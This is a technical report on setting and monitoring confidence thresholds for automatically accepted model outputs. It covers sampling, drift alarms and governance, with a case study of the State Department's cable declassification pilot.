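The overall error rate would be even lower in ordinary use, because real delistings are much rarer than in the benchmark, where a third of records are positive. If only 1% of records were positive and Gemini 3.6 Flash handled each class as it did in the test, less than 0.1% of accepted records would be wrong, but the error rate among accepted positives would still be 44%.

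Separate thresholds make sense for classes that differ in error rate or in the cost of an error. In the running example, 7,000 of the accepted outputs are account numbers and payment amounts with a 3% error rate. If an error in one of these costs $500, reviewing them all costs $3,500 a month and saves $84,000 by catching 80% of the 210 errors. Even if reviewers wrongly change 1% of the correct values, at a cost of about $34,000, review is still worthwhile. For the other 63,000 outputs, with an average error rate of 0.8%, the $20 loss and the original threshold may be appropriate.

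The class must be something known before review, such as the field type or the model's answer. *DelistBench* recommends automatically clearing low-risk negatives and checking the records the model labels positive. This would catch many wrong dates, but it would miss delistings the model had labelled negative. Gemini 3.6 Flash missed about 7% of the positives in the full benchmark, and the other systems with web access missed between 13% and 17%. *DelistBench* therefore also calls for the workflow to find a minimum share of real events.

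Setting a separate threshold for each class takes more labels. If an organisation certifies five classes at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit can be as high as 25%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, it can certify each class at 99% confidence. With a 1% error limit and no errors found, this takes 459 labels per class, or 2,295 in all, compared with 299 to certify only the average error rate. A common threshold that must meet all five limits needs no such correction, because it passes only if every class passes, and a class over its limit passes with a probability of at most 5%. Each class then needs 299 labels, but the most difficult class determines the threshold for all five.

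### The band average and its lower edge

A limit on the average error rate also allows high error rates among the outputs just above the threshold. In the running example, a 2% limit would allow 80% of outputs to be accepted, since 1.9% of those would be wrong. But the 10,000 accepted outputs closest to the threshold would have an error rate of 8%, far above the 3.1% at which review pays for itself. The accurate outputs at the top of the ranking lower the average, but they don't reduce the loss from each error.

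Wang and colleagues found the same effect in one of their tests, in which the model Qwen2.5-32B answered common-sense questions and the error limit was 20%. When their method extended a safe threshold, it accepted about 10.3 more answers per 100 questions. Of these, 2.4 were wrong, an error rate of 23.4%. The error rate among all accepted answers was only 7.8%, well within the limit.

An average limit suits an organisation that has promised a certain quality for the accepted stream as a whole. The error rate near the threshold is the better guide to whether one more group of outputs should skip review, and it matters to customers whose documents tend to score there. An organisation can apply both limits and use the stricter threshold.

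Estimating the error rate just above the threshold requires a separate sample. A random 300 of the 10,000 lowest-scoring accepted outputs would contain about 12 errors, giving a 95% interval from 2.1% to 6.9%. That range includes the break-even rate of 3.1%, so 300 checks would not be enough to decide whether to review the group. About 2,000 checks would probably be enough. At $0.50 each, they would cost $1,000, and the decision is worth $1,400 a month.

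## Detecting change and deciding when to revise the threshold

A threshold chosen using outputs from one period can later let through too many errors if the inputs, the model, the scoring method or the definition of a correct output changes. These changes affect the recorded rates in different ways.

| Change | Example | Coverage | Correction rate in the queue | High-confidence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
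| New inputs | A supplier redesigns its invoices | Falls if the new invoices get low scores | May rise if they get low scores | Rises if the model misreads them with high scores |
| New model version | The vendor replaces the model | Can move either way | Can move either way | Can move either way |
| New scoring method | Agreement between runs replaces token probabilities | Usually moves | Usually moves | Usually moves |
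| New definition of correct | Companies' legal names become mandatory | Stays the same | Moves once reviewers apply it | Moves once auditors apply it |

A new scoring method can raise the error rates among both accepted and queued outputs without changing any of the outputs. Suppose the new method puts half of the running example's middle band above the threshold. The model still makes the same 5,300 errors, but coverage rises from 70% to 80%, the error rate among accepted outputs rises from 1% to 1.9%, and the error rate in the queue rises from 15.3% to 19%.

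A new model version, scoring method or definition needs fresh validation before release. For a new scoring method, auditors can rescore a stored random sample from all bands and reuse its reference verdicts, provided the new method was not trained on them. The old verdicts don't apply to a new model's outputs, but auditors who recorded the correct values can grade the new outputs against them. After a change of definition, auditors have to regrade the stored sample before comparing error rates from before and after the change.

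Planned new inputs, such as a new type of document, can start in the review queue, but others arrive without notice. Software can detect a change in the mix of inputs without human verdicts, but many such changes do no harm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers the monitoring of systems whose true outcomes arrive late, argues that harmless shifts should not trigger costly intervention. A change in the inputs is a good reason to check more outputs, but the decision to revise a threshold should depend on the error rate.

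### A standing sample of accepted outputs

As the running example showed, the correction rate doesn't include errors above the threshold, so the queue can seem to improve while the accepted stream gets worse. Suppose the model becomes overconfident, and 1,000 wrong outputs that used to go to review now score above the threshold. The queue's error rate falls from 15.3% to 12.4%, while the accepted stream's rises from 1% to 2.4%. A manager who watches only the queue would see a rising approval rate and might lower the threshold.

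To detect this, an organisation needs a standing random sample from the accepted stream. Suppose auditors check 300 high-band outputs every month and raise an alarm if they find seven or more errors. At the usual error rate of 1%, they expect three errors, and the chance of at least seven is 3.3%. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.967¹² ≈ 0.33,

or about a third. If the error rate rises to 3%, the alarm sounds in 80% of months. If it rises only to 2%, the alarm sounds in 39% of months.

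These figures assume that the auditors make no mistakes and that the usual error rate really is 1%. If the auditors wrongly count 1% of correct outputs as errors and catch 80% of real ones, the alarm sounds in nearly 30% of months even when the model hasn't changed. It is therefore important to recheck each recorded error, as recommended earlier, before it counts toward the seven. If the usual rate is really 1.5%, the alarm sounds about one month in six. An earlier audit of 1,000 outputs could easily have produced an estimate of 1% when the true rate was 1.5%.

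### Control charts and CUSUM tests

A control chart plots each month's error rate against a fixed limit. The customary upper limit is three standard errors above the usual rate:

p₀ + 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

With p₀ at 1% and n at 300, the limit is 2.7%, or 8.2 errors, so nine or more errors in a month trigger the alarm. False alarms are very rare, but the rule also rarely catches a moderate increase early, because it doesn't combine results across months.

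A CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence over from month to month. A simple version is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

where x_t is the number of errors found in month t and k is an allowance between the number expected at the usual rate and the number expected at the rate to be detected. To detect an increase from 1% to 2%, which means three and six expected errors, k can be 4. Suppose the alarm sounds when S reaches 7. After months with 6, 5, 6 and 6 errors, S is 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month although no single month had seven errors.

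The table compares the three rules. The delays are calculated assuming that the error rate rises just before a monthly sample and that S starts at zero.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms at 1% | Average time to alarm at 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven errors in a month | 31 months | 2.5 months | 1.3 months |
| Nine errors in a month (control chart) | 278 months | 6.6 months | 1.8 months |
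| CUSUM with k = 4 and a limit of 7 | 240 months | 4.1 months | 2.0 months |

At an error rate of 2%, the accepted stream contains 700 extra errors a month. About 4,600 of these get through before the control chart signals a change, compared with about 2,900 for the CUSUM test and 1,800 for the seven-error rule. The CUSUM test is therefore the best of the three for an organisation that is concerned about a moderate increase and can't handle frequent false alarms. If false alarms take little effort to investigate, the seven-error rule is better.

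### Intervals that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if it is calculated once. Someone who recalculates it after every check will eventually get an interval that excludes the true rate by chance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each check, with a small chance δ that any of them ever excludes the true rate.

The betting method described earlier can produce such a sequence. To find a lower limit, the auditor bets that the error rate is above m, so errors now increase the stake. After t checks, the stake is

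E_t(m) = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − m))

Here z is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one, and λ is the size of the bet, which the auditor chooses before seeing the verdict. As before, the auditor can rule out m once the stake reaches 1/δ, and in this case can also rule out every lower rate. Bets in the opposite direction give an upper limit, and an interval with both limits has to divide δ between them.

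With m = 1%, λ = 2.02 and δ = 5%, each error triples the stake, each correct output reduces it by 2%, and the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20. If the true error rate is 3%, the alarm takes about a month's sample on average to sound. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the system's life, compared with about 33% every year for the seven-error rule.

However, a long period of good results makes the test slow. After a year at 1%, the stake has shrunk so much that if the error rate then rises to 3%, the alarm takes about nine more months. CUSUM avoids this because S never falls below zero, but it has no lifetime limit on false alarms. As a compromise, an organisation can start a new confidence sequence each year, which limits false alarms to one year in 20 on average. A change late in the year can still take months to detect. More frequent restarts shorten the delay but need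 a higher alarm limit to keep the same yearly risk of a false alarm.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a confidence sequence and also allow for uncertainty about the original error rate. They raise an alarm when the lower limit on the average error rate since deployment exceeds the upper limit on the original error rate plus a tolerance. They also use prediction-powered inference to supplement human verdicts with machine verdicts.

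In one test, a monitor tracked the errors of a small language model that answered questions, using one human verdict and 15 machine verdicts at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The alarm sounded at about step 500, compared with about 530 when the monitor used human verdicts alone. Machine verdicts thus saved about 30 of the 250 human checks otherwise needed after the error rate passed the limit. The test allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would have taken longer. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment, because the good early results offset the later errors.

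### What happens after a severe shift

Kotte tested what happens when the inputs change drastically and nobody recalibrates the threshold. Kotte set thresholds using models' outputs on one dataset, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among accepted outputs, and then applied them to the models' outputs on a different dataset. The shifts were from news articles to social media, from news articles to Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to search queries. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded 10%. In the other two, almost no outputs were accepted.

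An adaptive threshold, which moved after every output, also missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, at each of seven step sizes. Average errors on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so by the formula for the minimum share to withhold, any method would have had to send at least 33% to 82% of outputs to review. The adaptive threshold did much better on milder changes. When Kotte split datasets by the order of their records, the fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 settings and the adaptive one missed it in 1.

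These results are weak evidence about adaptive thresholds in general, because the printed update rule appears to run in the wrong direction. It is

λ_t = λ_{t−1} + γ(α − loss_t)

where λ is now the threshold, γ the step size and α the target. A withheld output has a loss of zero. An accepted wrong output has a loss of 1, which lowers the threshold, so the system accepts more after an error. In 9 of the 16 transfers, the adaptive threshold withheld 17% of outputs or less, which is what one would expect from such a rule. A rule that raised the threshold after errors would probably have withheld more.

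Kotte also tested a monitor with full feedback (a verdict on every output, including those it withheld). For each candidate threshold, the monitor calculates an upper limit on the error rate that stays valid however often it is checked. It uses the loosest threshold with a limit of 10% or less, and withholds everything if no threshold qualifies. It had no violations in the 16 transfers. It accepted 65% to 97% of outputs on other, easier streams, but those figures don't show that it accepted a useful share in the 16 transfers. The upper limits describe past outputs, so the monitor needs some bad verdicts before it can react to a sudden change.

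In the running example, reviewers already check every output below the threshold, so only the automatically accepted outputs lack verdicts. If reviewers checked all of those too, automatic acceptance would save no work. Checking a random sample of them supplies the missing information with much less work, although the limits are wider.

### From an alarm to a new threshold

After an alarm, the organisation should send more outputs to review before it investigates. At an error rate of 3%, the accepted outputs contain 1,400 extra errors a month, which cost $28,000 at $20 each. Raising the threshold to reach 60% coverage sends another 10,000 outputs to review, at a cost of $5,000. Raising it helps only if the new errors have scores near the threshold. If they come from a layout that the model misreads with high confidence, every output with that layout should go to review, whatever its score.

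Meanwhile, auditors can check whether the alarm was false by reviewing another 1,000 random outputs from the original high band. If they treat 18 or more errors as confirmation of a rise, they will wrongly confirm one about 1% of the time when the true error rate is still 1%, and will miss a rise to 3% about 1% of the time. A rise to 2% is harder to confirm and may need a larger sample.

To find the cause, auditors can start with the logs and compare error rates by supplier, document type, model version and date. They can also regrade some old outputs to check that they haven't become stricter. *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a CUSUM test that finds groups with unreliable scores without naming the groups in advance. The test uses part of the audit data to train models that predict where the scores will be too high or too low. It then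 sorts the remaining outputs by predicted discrepancy and adds up the observed discrepancies in that order. An early, steep peak in the sum points to a small group with badly wrong scores. The test needs enough errors to learn from, so a month's sample with seven errors will rarely be enough.

The outputs accepted before the alarm are already in use, and some may need re-review. Rechecking only the outputs accepted since the last month without an alarm is not enough, because one in five months with a 3% error rate passes the check. If the cause is a new invoice layout, reviewers can recheck every output from that layout. If nobody knows the cause, auditors can draw new random samples from earlier weeks until they find when the error rate rose.

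A confidence sequence lets auditors stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) develops one for checking labels in a fixed dataset. The method predicts how often each group of records needs correction, samples more from large groups with uncertain labels, and uses each expert verdict to correct the overall prediction. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, it needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier confidence sequence. When records were selected at random, the new method needed 814 checks, so most of the saving came from the better interval and the predictions.

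Lin and colleagues' method suits a backlog of accepted outputs because the backlog no longer changes. It doesn't detect changes in a live stream, and it treats expert verdicts as correct. A margin of error of two percentage points is too wide for a stream with a 1% error rate, but it would be enough to decide whether a suspect layout with perhaps 20% errors needs a full re-review.

Once the cause is fixed, the organisation has to validate a threshold on outputs produced after the fix, using the methods described earlier for choosing one. The samples that triggered the alarm are unsuitable because they were selected for having many errors. If the true error rate was 1% all along, months that trigger the seven-error alarm average 7.5 errors and the months that follow average 3, so even a fix that did nothing would seem to have cut the error rate by 60%.

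Evidence for loosening the threshold is easier to collect than evidence for tightening it. While the threshold is at 60% coverage, reviewers already check the extra 10,000 outputs a month that would pass at 70%, and their verdicts show how often these are wrong, after allowing for reviewers' mistakes. Several months of stable results from this group, together with a random sample of the outputs that are still accepted, would justify asking whoever has authority over the threshold to lower it again.

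### Switching rules in industrial inspection

Factories have long used similar rules for inspecting batches of goods. The international standard ISO 2859-1 has three levels of sampling inspection: normal, tightened and reduced. According to ISO (1999), the rules for switching between them protect the customer when quality deteriorates and allow lower inspection costs when it is good. The rules are meant for a long series of batches, which may consist of data or records as well as goods. A newer edition, ISO (2026), also covers skip-lot inspection, in which some batches pass without inspection.

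SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the conditions for each switch.

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened | Normal | 5 consecutive batches pass |
| Tightened | Inspection discontinued | 5 batches fail under tightened inspection |
| Normal | Reduced | A running score of good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced | Normal | 1 batch fails |

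Under these rules, each month's check of 300 outputs from an accepted stream could count as a batch that fails if it contains seven or more errors. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of two failures in a given five months is only about 1%. At 3%, the second failure comes after about two and a half months, when about 3,500 extra errors have already gone through. Because accepted outputs go straight into use, waiting for a second failure is too slow, and the first should at least trigger temporary tightening and a follow-up sample. Weekly batches would also shorten the delay, but they would need more checks in total to be as reliable.

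The condition for returning to normal, passing five monthly checks in a row, carries over better. The chance of meeting it is about 0.03% at an error rate of 3%, but still 8% at an error rate of 2%. An organisation that wants to rule out a doubling to 2% therefore needs to take larger samples or allow fewer errors per check while the threshold is tightened. ISO's tightened inspection also makes a batch harder to pass.

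### Thresholds that follow noise

An organisation might instead adjust its threshold every month, raising it when the sample contains more than the expected three errors and lowering it when there are fewer. Even if the true error rate stays at 1%, this rule raises the threshold in 35% of months and lowers it in 42%, so the threshold changes in more than three months out of four. Each move between 70% and 60% coverage adds or removes 10,000 reviews a month, which makes it hard to employ the right number of reviewers.

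Lowering the threshold after a month when the sample happened to contain few errors lets more errors through. The next sample then comes from a different set of outputs, so nobody can tell whether a change in the error rate comes from the model or the new threshold. To avoid this, the organisation can leave the threshold unchanged while the error rate is below the alarm limit but the evidence is not yet strong enough to justify lowering the threshold. After any change, auditors should also keep sampling the original high-confidence band, using the same score limits, so that they can compare its error rate from month to month.

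## Published audit results from deployed programmes

The US State Department uses a model to help decide which old diplomatic cables it can declassify, and it has published its cut-off scores and the results of four human checks. Cables are messages between the department in Washington and its embassies and consulates. Under a presidential order, classified records lose their protection after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to exempt them. People used to read every cable for this review and declassified 98% to 99% of what they read, as an official explains in the transcript of the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). (FOIA is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.)

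The workload was about to become too large for the staff. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the division that reviews the cables, wrote in a 2023 article for the American Historical Association that his division reviews over 100,000 cables a year and will have to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030.

### Two cut-offs and a test on 1997 cables

The model learned from people's decisions on cables from 1995 and 1996, and it gives each new cable a score from 0 to 1. Cables that score near 0 resemble those that people declassified, and cables that score near 1 resemble those they exempted, so the model is confident at both ends of the scale and unsure in the middle. A poster by Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, sets out a scheme in which scores below 0.10 mean declassify, scores above 0.90 mean exempt, and people read everything in between.

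The cut-off in use may not have been 0.10. The State Department's slides, *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), show 0.10 in a diagram but 0.01 in the tables of results. The lower cut-off determines which cables can skip review, so the published error rates can't be tied to a definite cut-off.

| Model's decision | 1997 cables (test) | 1998 cables, first round | 1998 cables, after retraining |
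|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 (62%) | 72,891 (60%) | 91% |
| Exempt | 883 (1%) | 1,427 (1%) | 1% |
| Unsure | 28,433 (36%) | 47,218 (39%) | 8% |

For the 1997 cables, the department could compare the model's decisions with a complete human review. Reviewers had exempted 346 of the cables that the model would have declassified, or 0.71%. They had declassified 164 of the 883 that it would have exempted, or 18.6%. Overall, the model's confident decisions agreed with those of the reviewers 98.97% of the time.

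Declassifying every cable unread would have matched the reviewers' decisions 96.53% of the time, which makes that figure less impressive. Reviewers had exempted the remaining 3.47%, or about 2,700 cables. The model would have declassified 346 of these (13%), even though its error rate among the cables it marked for declassification was below 1%.

### How coverage rose

The department then used the model on the 121,536 cables from 1998. In the first round, the model made confident decisions on 61% of them. This rose to 92% after people checked some of these decisions and the data scientists retrained the model.

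Stehle and colleagues credit the increase to the retraining and a check of just 2.5% of the decisions. Manual review may also have contributed, since they mention that it greatly reduced the number of unsure cables. People decided 20% of all cables, or about 24,300. The retrained model's unsure and exempted cables account for about 10,900 of these, if the percentages refer to the whole set, and the quality checks for at most another 5,500. That leaves about 8,000 cables, which reviewers probably took from the original unsure group before the retraining. The published figures don't separate the model's improvement from the effect of removing difficult cables by hand.

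The model was confident in 92% of its decisions, but coverage was about 80%, partly because people checked every cable it marked for exemption. The accepted stream therefore contained only cables that the model had declassified.

Stehle and colleagues report that the live review saved over 80% of the time that reading every cable would have taken. That roughly matches the share of cables that nobody had to read, but the cables left for people were harder. If each took twice as long as an easy cable, the saving would be about 67%. In October 2023, before the later gains, Charlston put the reduction in labour at over 60%, including the data scientists' time.

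### Four human checks

Reviewers checked the model's decisions in two rounds, before and after the retraining. Stehle and colleagues give the number of cables and the percentage agreement for each check. The disagreement counts below are calculated from those percentages. Where a rounded percentage fits two possible counts, the exact 95% interval covers both.

| Check | Cables | Expected agreement | Observed agreement | Disagreements | 95% interval for disagreement |
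|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, declassified by model | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 1 or 2 | 0.002% to 0.45% |
| First, exempted by model | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% | 187 | 11.4% to 15.0% |
| Second, declassified by model | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 10 or 11 | 0.24% to 0.96% |
| Second, exempted by model | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% | 169 or 170 | 37% to 47% |

The poster spreads these figures across several charts, but the slides confirm how they pair up in the first round. The model exempted exactly 1,427 cables, and the expected agreement rates of 81.4% and 99.3% match the test results for exempted and declassified cables from 1997, respectively. The two samples total 3,014 cables, the number the State Department lists as flagged for quality control.

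Reviewers checked all of the exempted cables from 1998 and 2.2% of the declassified ones. The 3,014 cables they checked are therefore not a simple random sample of the 1998 set, though they make up 2.5% of it. Because reviewers checked every cable in the group of 1,427, the interval for that group is useful only for predicting how the model would do on similar cables.

The 58.1% in the last line of the table doesn't match any whole number of cables out of 405, because 235 would be 58.0% and 236 would be 58.3%. Perhaps a few cables had no final verdict, or the count is off by one, but neither would change the interval much.

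For the accepted stream, the second check of declassified cables matters most. The upper limit on its disagreement rate is just under 1%, which is consistent with the stated accuracy of 99%, plus or minus one percentage point. But if about 97,000 cables were declassified without anyone reading them, a disagreement rate of 0.5% implies that a reviewer would have objected to about 500 of them (interval about 230 to 940).

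People exempted about 2% of the whole set, or some 2,400 cables. If another 500 should have been exempt, the programme missed about one in six of the cables that needed protection. This rough estimate is close to the one in eight from the 1997 test.

Disagreement among declassified cables rose between the two rounds, from about 0.1% to about 0.5%. Chance could explain part of this, but some increase is to be expected when a model starts accepting cables that it was unsure about before. Suppose the rate among the original 60% of cables stayed at 0.1%. To bring the average for the full 91% up to 0.5%, the rate among the added cables would have to be

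(0.91 × 0.5% − 0.60 × 0.1%) / 0.31 ≈ 1.3%

The retrained model may have sorted some of the original cables differently, so this is only an illustration. Results by score would show directly how often the model was wrong near the cut-off, but the department has published only averages for each group.

### What agreement with a reviewer proves

All of these rates treat the reviewer's decision as correct. Eric Stein, a senior official in the programme, told the committee that the team had assumed people's decisions on the 1995 and 1996 cables were perfect, and acknowledged that this was a risk. With any answer key built from past approvals, a mistake that the model has learned and later reviewers repeat will count as correct.

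It is also unclear whether the reviewers knew what the model had decided. Charlston describes them as "confirming those results", much as they would check each other's work. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) lists a step in which staff loaded the model's predictions into the reviewers' software. Both sources suggest, but don't establish, that the reviewers saw the predictions.

The results are compatible with anchoring. People reviewed the 1997 cables in the ordinary manual process, apparently without seeing the model's recommendations, and disagreed with the model on 0.71% of the cables it would have declassified. At that rate, the first check of 1998 cables should have produced about 11 disagreements. It produced only one or two, which would very rarely happen by chance alone.

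Other explanations are possible. The 1998 set seems to have contained fewer sensitive cables, with 2% exempted in the end, compared with 3.5% in 1997. Adjusting for this lowers the expected number of disagreements to six or seven, which still leaves a gap. The model may also have improved. According to Charlston, reviewers read a sample of 1998 cables in March 2023, and the data scientists retrained the model on that sample before it produced the 72,891 declassifications. But Stehle and colleagues attribute those declassifications to the initial model, before any manual review of 1998 cables.

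Charlston adds that the predictions for 1998 included the sample used for retraining, which provided "an easy check" on the software. The order of events matters because agreement on cables the model was trained on is weak evidence of how it will perform on others. The published accounts don't rule out that some of the retraining cables were also among the 1,587, or that cables from the first check reappeared in the second.

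Charlston also claims that the software reduces labour without any loss of quality. Testing this would require measuring how often human reviewers disagree with each other. A model that disagrees with a reviewer on 0.5% of these cables is performing as well as can be expected if two reviewers working independently would disagree on 1%, but it is adding errors if they would disagree on only 0.1%. The department has reported that the project exposed inconsistencies in human decisions, but not how common they were.

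To find out more, the department could fairly easily plant cables that people exempted in earlier years among those marked for declassification, and hide the model's decision from half of the reviewers.

### The check with 58.1% agreement

In the second check, reviewers rejected about 170 of the 405 exemptions they looked at, compared with about 61 at the expected agreement of 85%. According to Stehle and colleagues, reviewers had misinterpreted the guidance on declassification, and the problem went away after the department reinforced its policy with them.

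This explanation is plausible, since agreement on exempted cables had been 86.9% in the first round. But Stehle and colleagues don't give the agreement rate after the correction, so readers can't check how much of the gap it closed. The retraining might also have made the model worse at recognising cables that needed protection. Or the 405 cables could have been harder than those in the first check, especially if the model had newly decided to exempt them.

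If the explanation is right, it also casts some doubt on the more important result of 99.5%. The reviewers declassified cables that should have stayed exempt, and reviewers who make this mistake will also approve the model's declassifications too readily. At the expected rate, about 344 of the 405 exemptions would have been justified, and reviewers rejected about 109 of these, or 32%. If the reviewers who checked the 2,037 declassified cables missed sensitive ones at the same rate, the 10 disagreements they recorded would correspond to about 15 real errors, an error rate of about 0.7% instead of 0.5%.

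The mistake could have been more or less common among the declassified cables, and different people may have checked them. The misreading may also have begun earlier. Verdicts from the first check helped retrain the model, so if those reviewers had already misunderstood the guidance, the model would have learned to repeat their mistakes.

The department caught the problem because it had an expected rate for each type of decision. An overall average would have concealed it. With each group weighted by its size, agreement in the second round was

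(0.91 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 58.1%) / 0.92 ≈ 99.0%

and nobody would have had a reason to look further.

### Unequal harm

A wrongly exempted cable stays secret longer than it should, which harms historians and the public, but people in this programme check every exemption, so most of these mistakes take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Declassifying a cable by mistake can reveal information that damages national security, and the department can't take that information back once someone has copied it.

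The model was wrong far more often when it exempted a cable, but people found the 187 disagreements in the first check because they read all 1,427 cables. The estimated 500 disagreements in the accepted stream are a much smaller share of a much larger group, of which people read only a sample. Most of the expected harm probably comes from the declassified cables, even though their error rate is much lower.

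At the committee meeting, Jason Baron, a professor at the University of Maryland, pointed out that 98% accuracy on a million documents means 20,000 errors. He asked what the department would do if one of them ended up in the newspapers. Stein replied that this could happen any day, that people make mistakes too, and that the alternative might be to release nothing. His point about human error is fair, but to show that the model is no worse, the department would need to know how often its reviewers wrongly declassify cables.

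Later checks should catch some errors. The department also searches for highly classified or sensitive information, and it checks for personal information before posting cables online. No figures are available for how many mistaken declassifications these steps catch.

The agreement rates also cover only part of the decision to release a cable. The model assesses whether the State Department itself has a reason to keep a cable secret, but cables can also contain another agency's classified information, and that agency then has to decide. Stein told the Office of Government Information Services meeting that the model had not been very good at identifying such cables because it had far fewer examples to learn from. A cable that the checks counted as correctly declassified may therefore still need to stay secret to protect another agency's information.

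### What the department has published since

The State Department said the model had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024. This total may include many of the more than 300,000 cables used for training and testing in the pilot, so it isn't a count of cables that skipped human review. The department was improving the part of the system that identifies cables for other agencies and designing a dashboard to monitor the model. The department expected reviewers to notice when the cables' topics drifted.

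The State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) says the department had continued the programme with cables from 1999 and was still posting 1997 cables online. Its description of this work doesn't include cut-offs, sample sizes or agreement rates for the 1999 cables.

The 1998 results can't substitute for these, because each year's cables cover new events and topics, and the reasons for secrecy also change. Stein gave the example of a subject that suddenly becomes sensitive again after years of being harmless. To notice such a change, the department would need to check a new random sample of each year's declassified cables against current guidance.

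## Who decides on thresholds and what rules require

An audit can show that about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on who is harmed, how badly, and what it would cost to prevent the errors. Setting a threshold therefore requires both policy choices, which someone must be accountable for, and statistical estimates, which shouldn't depend on anyone's preferences.

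### Policy choices and estimates

| Policy choice | Related estimate |
|---|---|
| What counts as a wrong output | How many sampled outputs are wrong by that definition |
| The highest tolerable error rate | The measured error rate and its interval |
| The weight of each kind of harm | How often each kind of error occurs |
| How many reviews to pay for | The share of errors that reviewers catch |
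| The tolerable chance of approving too loose a threshold | The upper limit at that confidence level |

The confidence level in the last row is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical setting. In the earlier test of thresholds, 7 of 700 accepted outputs were wrong. The 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate was 1.9%, so the threshold met the 2% maximum. At 99% confidence, the upper limit is about 2.3%, so the same threshold fails. The right confidence level depends on how much worse it is to let too many errors through than to review outputs needlessly.

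Changing the cost assigned to an error can also reverse a decision about review, even when the evidence stays the same. In the running example, skipping review of the accepted account numbers and payment amounts is only just justified if an error costs $20, but all of them need review if it costs $500, as shown earlier.

### Three roles and a conflict of interest

It makes sense to divide the work among three parties. The system owner, who runs the workflow, proposes a threshold and supplies the reviewers and the logs. An independent audit function draws the sample, obtains the reference verdicts and calculates the intervals. A body that answers for the losses, such as a risk committee, sets the tolerable error rate and the weight of each harm, and then accepts or rejects the remaining risk.

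The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for US banks, calls the second party's task "effective challenge". According to the guidance, the people who do it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. An auditor who can calculate an upper limit but can't stop a release lacks that standing. In a bank, model validators usually do this work, and internal audit checks whether they do it properly but doesn't repeat it. The guidance puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on how the organisation is structured, so a small company could use a qualified person from another department.

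Independence matters most when the team that sets the threshold is rewarded for coverage. In the running example, raising coverage from 70% to 80% saves $5,000 a month in review costs but adds $12,800 in losses from errors, most of which probably fall on other departments, suppliers or customers. The team meets its goal even though the organisation loses a net $7,800 a month.

The team can get this result without falsifying anything. At 80% coverage, the test found 15 errors in 800 accepted outputs, which was too many to meet the 2% limit. If the team reclassifies six of them as ambiguous documents, nine errors remain, the upper limit falls to just under 2%, and the threshold passes. Some of those documents may really be ambiguous, so someone without a stake in the answer should decide.

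Practitioners have raised the same concern. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Another said companies lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to other people.

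Basing bonuses on errors as well as coverage would reduce the conflict. Another way to reduce it would be to let the owner and the auditors each tighten or suspend automatic acceptance on their own, but allow only the body that accepts the risk to loosen it.

### A threshold decision record

A threshold decision record shows what the risk-accepting body agreed to and the evidence it used. The table gives an illustrative record for the running example. Account numbers and payment amounts go to review whatever their score, which lowers coverage from 70% to 63%.

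| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Fields from document types that auditors have already checked, except account numbers and payment amounts |
| Versions | Extraction model 4.1; confidence score 2.0; review instructions 7 |
| Threshold | 0.95, which accepts 63,000 outputs a month and leaves 37,000 for review |
| Target | At most 2% of accepted outputs wrong, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | 5 wrong in a random 630 accepted outputs: 0.8%, with an upper limit of 1.7% |
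| Results by subgroup | Account numbers and payment amounts: 2 wrong in 70 (95% interval 0.3% to 9.9%). Outputs just above the threshold: 12 wrong in 300 (2.1% to 6.9%) |
| Accepted risk | About 500 wrong outputs a month, or 1,050 at the upper limit; $10,000 to $21,000 at $20 each |
| Sampling plan | 300 random accepted outputs a month, with a second check of every recorded error |
| Alarm rule | Seven or more confirmed errors in a month: cut coverage and check another 1,000 outputs |
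| Authority to suspend | Head of document processing or head of audit, each acting alone; only the risk committee can restore the threshold |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or on any change to the model, the score or the definition of correct |

The line on accepted risk expresses the percentage as a number of errors and a sum of money, which a committee can more easily compare with other losses. It also shows the upper limit, so nobody can later claim that the committee agreed to exactly 500 errors.

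The subgroup results do not show whether outputs just above the threshold should go to review. The committee could approve the threshold on condition that auditors answer this question within three months by checking about 2,000 of these outputs.

Authority to suspend automatic acceptance is of little use without a plan for the outputs that would then need review. Suspension would add 63,000 reviews a month to the usual 37,000. Unless the organisation can find more reviewers, it has to decide in advance which outputs will wait.

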